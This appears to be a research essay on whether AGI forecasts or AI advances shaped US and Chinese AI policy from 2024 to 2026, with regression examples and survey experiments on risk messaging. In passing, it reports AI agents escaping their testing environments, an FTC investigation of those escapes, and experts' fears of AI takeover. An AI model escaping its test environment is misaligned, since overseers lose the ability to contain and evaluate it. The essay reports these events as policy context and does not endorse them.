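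Sheehan, one of the experts interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says that Americans judge every development by whether AGI is close, while "China evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind." He says Xi is interested in AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Similarly, *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places Chinese AI policy in a long history of using science to develop the country and strengthen the state.

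Plans like these can still lead towards AGI. Qian argues that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge from robots and contact with the physical world, whereas Americans expect software to improve itself rapidly. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a local version of the Chinese idea, in which AI learns from the whole range of human activity and improves as people use it. So a factory programme could be part of an AGI strategy without looking like one. Qian suspects that each country's vision reflects the resources it already has, since China is strong in manufacturing and short of advanced chips. If so, even a widely read American forecast based on computing power would probably have done little to change Chinese plans.

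### Did American talk of a race create one?

Some critics think Americans created an AI race with China by saying there was one. A podcast guest in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* makes a version of this argument about chips. He says the Biden administration restricted exports because it wrongly thought AGI was "right around the corner", and that the restrictions pushed China's chip companies to work together and advance quickly.

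A forecast was responsible for China's later chip effort only if it was essential to the export controls and the controls were essential to the effort. Rivalry with China could explain the controls without any timeline. China also had its own reasons to want chips, and had already set up a national fund for the industry in 2014. If we guess a 20% chance that a timeline was essential to the controls, and a 50% chance that the controls were essential to the effort, the whole claim has a 10% chance of being right.

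The claim that speeches and essays influenced Chinese policy on their own, without the export controls, has even less support. In April 2025, Xi urged a national mobilisation for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*. Self-reliance is a more natural response to losing access to foreign chips than to American rhetoric, though rhetoric could have played a part, since Alexandr Wang's newspaper advertisement about winning "the AI War" had appeared three months earlier. Qing also complains in the essay about export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and never mentions an American race to AGI.

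Whether China is racing to build AGI depends on which Chinese actors are meant. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. The believer's stronger evidence concerns companies. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made clear that he was devoted to building AGI. The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people think, and he describes them as fast followers. Fast followers can see where OpenAI and Anthropic are heading from what they release, without needing a forecast.

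Companies that follow the leaders also need chips. Visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference heard that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best, and that training the best models still relied largely on foreign hardware, accessed through partners abroad (Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its best models may be a better sign of a government race than anything in the plans. Leaders of Chinese AI companies, however, told the visitors that they had felt no official pressure to close their models.

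### Chinese companies on AI that improves itself

Several Chinese company leaders now talk openly about AI that helps build better AI. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model development, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said a practical path to it already existed.

In July, Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), told staff that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales, and that its four priorities would include "fully self-training" AI and safety (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote (The Standard, *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*). In November he called self-improvement a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight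 (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, 2026).

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, is calmer than Tang. He calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, reports that he answered worries about Tencent being behind by calling the AI race a "long-term game". The contrast may partly reflect their companies' finances. Tencent can fund AI research from its other businesses, whereas Tang had good reason to make the work sound urgent, because Zhipu had sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares two days before his letter and planned to spend the money by the end of 2027.

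That figure comes from Zimubang's *The Chinese Company Most Like Anthropic Wants to Move Three Mountains* (2026), which also compares Tang's letter with a Google report from June, *From AGI to ASI*. Tang had already published a post in May calling long tasks the year's most likely breakthrough, so the Google report can't have given him that priority, though it could have influenced his other priorities.

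Interest in self-improvement extends beyond these companies. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a paper in which 35 researchers set out five levels of self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, found that Chinese company leaders, unlike their American rivals, don't write long essays about the danger. Tang's emphasis on safety is a partial exception. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so, they have accepted the part of the American forecasts that their own engineers can already observe.

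### The same model in two capitals

The American and Chinese reactions to Mythos are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The US vice president had read AI 2027 and many people in Washington knew its authors, while Chinese ministries had far fewer such links. Yet both governments became alarmed about the model's hacking abilities within about five months of each other. This supports the view that the model, rather than a scenario, drove the American reaction.

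The Chinese and US governments saw Mythos in light of different concerns. Chen included hacking in a list of six risks that began with threats to China's political system and ideology, including rumours spread by hostile forces using AI. Washington moved towards testing new models before release.

China may also have been reacting to Washington. Chen wrote five months after the White House briefing on Mythos, when the American alarm was public, and a security minister would take an interest in any weapon that worried his country's main rival. His article would be better evidence that Mythos itself mattered to Chinese officials if Chinese records showed them discussing it before they knew of the American reaction.

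## Timing and the problem of simultaneous AI advances

Comparisons as clean as the one between the American and Chinese reactions to Mythos are rare. Since late 2022, forecasts and new models have usually appeared close together, so a decision that follows both could be a response to either. Dates can still rule out some explanations. The table lists the main events in order and adds those of autumn 2026. It omits most model releases, which came every few weeks.

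| Period | Forecasts and warnings | Advances and incidents | Policy decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022–Mar 2023 | "The AI Dilemma" talk (Mar) | ChatGPT (Nov 30); GPT-4 (Mar 14) | US chip controls (Oct) |
| Apr–Dec 2023 | Extinction statement (May 30) | – | UK taskforce (Apr); UK summit announced (Jun 7); Biden's order (Oct 30) |
| 2024 | AI Impacts survey (Jan); *Situational Awareness* (Jun 4) | – | US commission proposes an AGI programme (Nov) |
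| Jan–Mar 2025 | Kokotajlo's AGI median moves from 2027 to 2028 (Feb) | DeepSeek R1 (Jan 20) | Trump revokes Biden's order (Jan 20) and issues his own (Jan 23); Vance's Paris speech (Feb) |
| Apr 2025–Mar 2026 | AI 2027 (Apr 3); median moves to 2030 (Nov) | Gemini 3 (Nov); Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb) | Genesis Mission (Nov) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Kokotajlo brings automated coding forward to mid-2028 (Apr 2) | Claude Mythos (Apr) | White House discusses reviewing models (May); voluntary testing order (Jun 2) |
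| Jul–Aug 2026 | AI 2040 (Jul 9); dates slightly earlier (Aug 16) | OpenAI models break out of a test (Jul) | – |
| Sep 1–Oct 4, 2026 | Coxon's resignation (Sep 8); Kokotajlo's Senate testimony (Sep 30) | AI-assisted cyberattacks rise | Order on the term "super intelligence" (Sep 29); Super Intelligence Force (Oct 4) |
| Oct 5–Dec 5, 2026 | Much shorter forecasts (Nov 10) | Unique Games proof (Oct 6); METR report (Nov 5); Riemann proof (Nov 20) | Trump–Xi talks (Nov 19) |

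### Why a regression can't separate them

An interrupted time series measures the effect of an event on something that was already changing. Suppose a researcher counts the official documents that mention AGI each month, then fits a line that can jump when a forecast comes out and when a new model does:

mentions = a + b × month + f × F + c × C + error

F is 0 before the forecast and 1 from then on, and C works the same way for the model. b is the trend, and f and c are the jumps the researcher credits to the forecast and the model. The numbers below are invented.

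| Month | F | C, same month | Mentions | C, a month earlier | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |

When the forecast and the model both come out in month 4, mentions jump by ten on top of a trend of two a month, so the researcher can learn only that f + c = 10. Crediting the forecast with all ten fits the data perfectly, as does crediting the model with all ten or supposing that the model added 30 and the forecast took away 20. More months of data wouldn't help, because F and C would be equal in every month. Statistical software usually drops one of the two indicators and attributes the whole jump to the other, and which one it drops can depend on the order in which the researcher typed them.

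If the AI model comes out a month before the forecast, the regression attributes six mentions to the model and four to the forecast. But that split depends entirely on the count for month 3. If there were 17 mentions that month instead of 20, the regression would attribute three to the model and seven to the forecast. Officials may also take a month to react to a new model, in which case some of the four mentions attributed to the forecast are late reactions to the model.

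The difficulty remains in a longer series. In five years of monthly data, two indicators that switch on a month apart near the middle have a correlation of about 0.87 once the trend is removed. This roughly doubles the standard error of each effect, which grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. Counts from neighbouring months also tend to be similar, and a researcher who ignores this will overestimate how precise the estimates are.

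Researchers testing whether forecasts influenced policy also need a measure of political change. Between the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, models improved and Aschenbrenner published his essay, yet governments lost interest in safety. Vance told the Paris audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible reasons. A researcher whose regression included only forecasts and models would have to conclude that one of them made officials care less, or that neither mattered.

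### Days, words and offices

Daily dates can separate events that monthly data group together. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones, on January 20, 2025. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order the same day, and Platformer describes the order he signed three days later as effectively ending safety testing requirements. R1 can't explain the repeal, though in monthly data it appears to. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, and most people outside the industry noticed R1 only the following week, when Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% on January 27. R1 could have influenced Vance's speech in Paris two weeks later. Daily dates help less when officials see a model before the public does, as they may have with Mythos.

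When the dates are too close to show whether a forecast influenced policy, wording can help, provided it comes only from the forecast. By late September 2026, Trump was calling AI "super intelligence". This is weak evidence that he borrowed from *Situational Awareness* or AI 2027, although both discuss superintelligence. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes it as an existing term of art that Trump was using to rebrand AI, and Nick Bostrom had used it in a book title in 2014. Trump's order of September 29 also told agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", so it covers today's chatbots, whereas the forecasters mean AI far beyond the best humans. Someone who had learned the word from AI 2027 would probably have kept its meaning. "Superhuman AI researcher", one of the forecasters' own milestones, would be much stronger evidence if it appeared in an official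 paper.

Another approach is to compare offices that knew a forecast with offices that didn't, since both saw the same models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) offers a possible case from June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lacked urgency about AI, while Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved. Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks had a representative in the White House who pushed for federal law to override state AI rules. Krishnan knew of AI 2027 and was among the officials most opposed to regulation. Bessent isn't known to have read it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reading the scenario made officials more alarmed. But the comparison covers only two or three people, and Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, had other reasons to dislike regulation.

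A proper comparison would use the change in each office's output instead of the total. Suppose an office that received the forecast went from 4 memos on AI risk to 14, and one that didn't went from 6 to 13. The forecast's effect would be 10 − 7, or three memos. That calculation assumes that a new AI model released in the same period would have affected both offices equally. A cybersecurity office will react more strongly to a hacking model than a trade office will, whether or not either has read the forecast, so the two offices need to do similar work.

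### When the forecasts moved later

The influence of forecasts is easiest to separate from that of AI advances when forecast dates move later while models improve. One such period began in summer 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's record of its authors' median dates for AGI.

| When | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft of AI 2027 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
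| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his forecast later partly for reasons unrelated to AI itself. He attributes his change in July 2025 partly to corrections to the team's forecasting model, and his change in November to early results from its replacement. Such changes are close to what an experimenter would want, because they don't simply follow the technology. But other forecasters were also moving their dates later. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, said in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that they were realising how uneven AI's abilities are, which is a judgement about the technology.

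Meanwhile, the models kept improving. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that coding agents had progressed faster over the previous three to five months than it had expected. Kokotajlo had estimated that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every five and a half months, and he shortened that estimate to four months.

Gary Marcus responded to the later dates by saying that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", and that the country needed to reconsider its policies and much of its economy. According to Marcus, Krishnan felt that someone had "sold" him "a bill of goods". Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. This overstated Kokotajlo's view, which was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", or closer to even odds.

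Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that 2027 had been their most likely single year, not their median, and added a note saying so to the scenario on November 22, 2025. The median was later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a few years before it. Their reply was right about the published version, but 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median from late 2022 until early 2025, including when the team wrote its first draft. Several newspapers then compared the old most likely year with the new median, so officials who saw only the headlines would have thought the forecast had slipped further than it had.

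If AI 2027 had been driving American policy, the later dates should have made the government less worried, while better models should have made it more worried if they were the cause. For several months neither happened. The administration kept opposing state AI safety bills and began to discuss reviewing new models only after Mythos.

An official who relied on AI 2027 had less reason to worry in May 2026 than when the scenario came out, yet the White House had become more worried. Even in August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put real progress at 70–90% of the speed the scenario had predicted. This is fairly good evidence that the White House was responding to Mythos rather than to the forecast. The evidence is limited because the forecasters had already moved their dates earlier again on April 2, few officials follow quarterly updates, and a reader from 2025 may simply have remembered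 "2027".

Steady improvement in AI seems to have changed little in the months before Mythos, until that one model caused alarm. This also counts against a simple capability explanation, and a researcher who measured capability by benchmark scores would miss it. Whittlestone had expected something similar. In November 2025 she wrote that "a stunning new capability" or a high-profile failure could revive political interest, and she advised preparing proposals for that moment.

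Krishnan's later statements hardly reflect either cause. On July 3, 2026, he told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. He said that making companies use lawyers to release a model was "never, never going to happen" under Trump, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* reports. By then he had seen forecast dates move later and then earlier, and had seen Mythos, but he still held the position that he said the administration had taken "from day one". Yet weeks before the interview, the same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and had delayed the launch of OpenAI's 5.6. Krishnan was ruling out only a permanent licensing agency, but the contrast shows that one adviser's statements may reveal little about what a government will do.

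### The shorter forecasts of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, where it saw internal data and interviewed staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that METR combined many tests into one score and estimated that Anthropic's internal models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, gaining about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. It thought that faster growth in training computation couldn't explain the change, but the public version of the results omits the specific evidence.

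Five days later, the AI 2027 team moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They got this figure by adding roughly 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. Under Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In August they had judged the real world to be behind the AI 2027 scenario, but they now put it five months ahead.

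All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep the AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of this before 2029. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

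Other people changed their forecasts after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's change may matter more in Washington than his technical standing suggests, since Marcus complained in 2025 that the White House took its cues from podcasts, including Patel's. On November 19, the military news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), about experts who think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, so the forecasts had reached a readership of defence officials within two weeks.

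This sequence is a problem for the regression above because METR's measurement moved the forecasts, so the forecast indicator partly measures capability. If the researcher's capability indicator uses only public models, it will miss an acceleration inside Anthropic, and the regression will attribute to the forecasters an effect that came from the technology. A decision in December 2026 that cited the new dates would also leave the forecasters' influence unclear, because METR's report would have existed without them. They could still have influenced the decision by turning a technical measurement into a date that a minister can remember.

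If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's internal models began to improve nearly twice as fast in October 2025, just before Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. But officials couldn't have reacted to this acceleration, because hardly anyone outside the company could see it.

### Autumn 2026

The events of autumn 2026 are the hardest to separate because warnings, attacks, scientific results and policy decisions came within weeks of one another. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, though he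 did not call it fake, and that he objected to private companies making such decisions alone. Evan Hubinger replied with his estimate of extinction risk and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger's number is a forecast of harm and gives no date for any AI capability. Any influence it had would have come more from his job than from a method like Cotra's or a scenario like Kokotajlo's. Warnings from insiders should therefore be listed separately when comparing what each explanation predicts.

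| Explanation | Order | Wording | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published timelines | Decisions follow a forecast or a change in its date | Dates; milestones such as automated research | A pause, or limits on automated AI research |
| Insiders' warnings | Decisions follow September 8 | Extinction; companies without a plan | Duties on AI companies; protection for staff who speak out |
| Advances and attacks | Decisions follow a particular model or breach | Names of models; hacking; infrastructure | Testing, repairs and channels for reporting incidents |
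| Older political aims | Decisions continue earlier plans | American leadership; China | Support for industry and few binding rules |

Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force at the start of October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The announcement came 26 days after Coxon's resignation. The AI 2027 team published much shorter dates more than five weeks after the announcement, so those dates can't have caused it. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August had moved its dates only slightly. Older forecasts may still have mattered. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance, who had read AI 2027, and Bessent as members of the Force.

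Trump's wording suggests that the task force serves older aims. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as saying its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, an aim he could also have stated in January 2025.

The content is more mixed. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups that the Force will contact: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and providers of critical infrastructure. Contacting infrastructure providers fits a response to cyberattacks. Another of the four leaders, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments, which suggests that the government was concerned about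 incidents. But Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the Force has no budget and no legal authority. The companies' safety accord, which Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed, has no penalties or timeline either. A president who expected automated AI research within 18 months would presumably have asked for more, so the content counts against the influence of both published timelines and Coxon's warning.

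The evidence that the warnings reached the administration is better. On October 3, Bessent said that AI companies must own the risks they create, and the title of Stan (2026), *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, gives his view of the alarm. He had evidently heard the warnings and disliked how insiders were making them. In the same interview, he said the United States would propose an incident warning system to China, which better fits the explanation from advances and attacks.

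The timing of the attacks fits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). But the agency published that finding on November 24, so the trend was much less obvious in early October than it is now. The agency also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, so an official could have worried about them without thinking AI had passed any new threshold.

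The best-known mathematical results came too late to explain the Force. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, on October 6 (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). AI had already solved other major problems by September 11, when 25 Fields Medal winners complained about the companies' pursuit of such problems (Terence Tao and colleagues, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, September 2026). But the Force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with companies and outside groups, not to respond to scientific results. If these results influenced policy, it was probably by making the forecasters easier to believe.

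Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, too late to have shaped the talks. The new forecasts, METR's report and the Qiushi essay all came just before the talks. A monthly count would show the shortest forecasts yet and the highest-level talks on AI in the same month, and anyone looking for influence would be tempted to connect them.

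That connection is doubtful because the subject was on the agenda before METR published anything. The United States announced a dialogue with China on AI after a summit in September, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent's proposal for a warning system followed on October 3. AI 2040, the forecasters' July proposal for delaying superintelligence, is a stronger candidate. Its measures include slower research, more transparency from the companies and a wider spread of power, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

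The talks produced little of that. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower version in November 2024, which covered decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders could agree to all of this without believing that AI will automate its own research in 2027, and nothing made public from the talks mentions slowing that research down.

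A monthly regression wouldn't help here, because September to December gives only four observations and there are at least five candidate causes: the insiders' warnings, the attacks, the mathematics, METR's report and the new forecasts. A dated draft of the American agenda for Shenzhen would be more useful. If an October version already included the guardrails, the November forecasts weren't the reason for them. If the guardrails first appeared between November 10 and 19, an investigator would still have to find out whether the drafter had been reading the forecasters, METR or Qiushi.

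## Experiments on what changes people's views of AI risk

No one can observe what an official who read a forecast would have decided without it, but a researcher can randomly choose who reads one in an experiment. If a company releases a startling new model in the meantime, readers and non-readers are equally likely to hear about it, so any difference between the two groups' average answers comes from either the forecast or chance. We couldn't use the monthly counts of official documents to separate the forecast's effect from the model's, because the two arrived together.

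The drawback of these experiments is their limited realism. Most use members of survey panels, who only read a page or so and answer some questions.

### One warning, three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang have come closest to directly testing how a timeline affects people's views. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The first group was told this AI would arrive in 2026, the second 2030 and the third 2060. A control group got no date.

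People who saw a forecast date worried slightly more about technological unemployment, but their support for retraining, a universal basic income, limits on automation and other policies hardly changed. Only the 2060 date raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because it seemed more believable. This should discourage anyone from publishing an early date to make people act faster. However, the difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups could be due to chance, so the result doesn't prove that the later date worked better.

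The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so a three-point shift in support for a policy would probably have gone unnoticed. The text was also about jobs, so the results may not apply to people who read *Situational Awareness* at the Pentagon, who have different worries.

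### Extinction in the headlines

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not tone.

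The third experiment went out to participants on June 13, 2024, nine days after Aschenbrenner published his essay. That timing would complicate a historical study, but it hardly matters here, because anyone who had heard of the essay was as likely to be assigned to the control group as to any other.

The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. The only hint that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the large number of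 hypotheses, and the larger third experiment found a small, insignificant rise instead.

The distraction argument looks weak as a claim about individual readers, who can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that it could still be true of institutions, which have limited money, staff and regulatory attention.

A message can raise concern without moving people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. If politicians respond mainly to voters, campaigners might do better to leave forecasts out of their messages.

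A live event can produce larger shifts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard with MIRI's Nate Soares, who is one of the paper's two authors. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by six percentage points in about an hour. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did.

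The experiment had no control group. The change took an hour, so new models can't explain much of it, but social pressure could. Also, 40 people who answered the first survey couldn't be matched to anyone in the second. The difference between newcomers and experts is still plausible. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, short readings didn't significantly change AI experts' beliefs.

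### Using AI instead of reading about it

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment on ChatGPT use for *Rage Against the Machine?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2025. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two texts and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

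Using it made people 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of AI, and 5 to 8 points more likely to see benefits. They didn't become more worried about their own jobs, but they expressed more support for government retraining and placed themselves further to the left.

Before collecting the data, Haslberger and colleagues predicted that users would become more fearful and more negative. They later explained the result by suggesting that people who expect to gain from AI still worry about everyone else. This may be right, but they hadn't registered it in advance, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the result than for the explanation. "Exposure to AI" can also mean different experiences. The participants used a chatbot that was then new, while White House officials reacted in the opposite way to Mythos,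 presumably because finding software vulnerabilities is more frightening than editing emails.

Haslberger and colleagues also review earlier experiments, whose results conflict. In one set, information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences, much as Menon and Zhang found. In another experiment, such information increased support for slowing technology down but not for compensating workers. Menon and Zhang also asked about limits on automation and found hardly any change in support, so a warning about jobs doesn't reliably make people want to slow technology down.

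An experiment can vary the forecast and the technology separately. In the invented example below, a researcher divides people into four groups and measures their concern about AI on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | No demonstration of a new model | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Forecast | 4.2 | 6.5 |

The forecast adds only 0.2 points when people haven't seen the model, but 1.5 when they have. We would expect this pattern if AI 2027 had prepared JD Vance to take the Mythos briefing seriously. But we can't test this for Vance, because we can't observe how he would have reacted to the forecast alone, to the briefing alone, or with neither.

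In *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, Haslberger sets out a design for an experiment with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. It uses two videos, each with a positive and a negative version. One gives expert predictions about AI's economic effects, and the other simulates working with AI as a colleague or a competitor. The outcomes concern social policy, but the same design would work for extinction risk or export controls.

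### Eight weeks of argument

A few headlines may be too little to change anyone's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much longer experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Over eight weeks, participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

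The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate did not cause all of that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

The project is only limited evidence that arguments about AI risk are useless. Its organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped to find the participants who were worried about AI. Such people have usually heard the main arguments already, whereas an official who has never thought about superintelligence is more like the newcomers at Harvard. Both sides could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they kept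 disagreeing. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theory, but said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would shift their views.

People can also disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe and still support the same policy. One participant thought "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were far too high. A politician who held this view could read the sceptics' case, keep a low estimate and still vote for the bill.

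*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a shorter exercise, a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States built one by 2035. Their average estimate was 34%, and their average 90% range was 11% to 61%. Aschenbrenner had forecast a government-led project of this kind.

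Final estimates in this workshop stayed close to initial ones, with an R² of 0.9, meaning that a straight line based on people's first answers accounts for 90% of the variation in their last ones. R² is a poor measure of persuasion, though, because it doesn't show how far people moved. If three people start at 10%, 20% and 30% and end at 40%, 50% and 60%, the R² is 1 even though each moved 30 percentage points. The moves in this workshop were small on average, but they weren't random. Eight of the 11 people raised their estimates because of data on 35 past American innovations, which showed, for example, that the government had led 78% of the megaprojects.

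One participant also cited the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI as a reason to expect a government project. If Aschenbrenner's essay did influence the commission, some of that influence reached the forecasters through the commission's call, which they might have taken for independent evidence.

Neither exercise randomly assigned participants to a forecast, so neither can show how a forecast affects its readers. People also resist changing their minds in similar exchanges on other subjects, though less uniformly than these two cases suggest. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

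### Officials as subjects

The best experiment on AI policy with real legislative offices measured attention. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. Engagement was measured by clicks on links, webinar registration and webinar attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that either was better.

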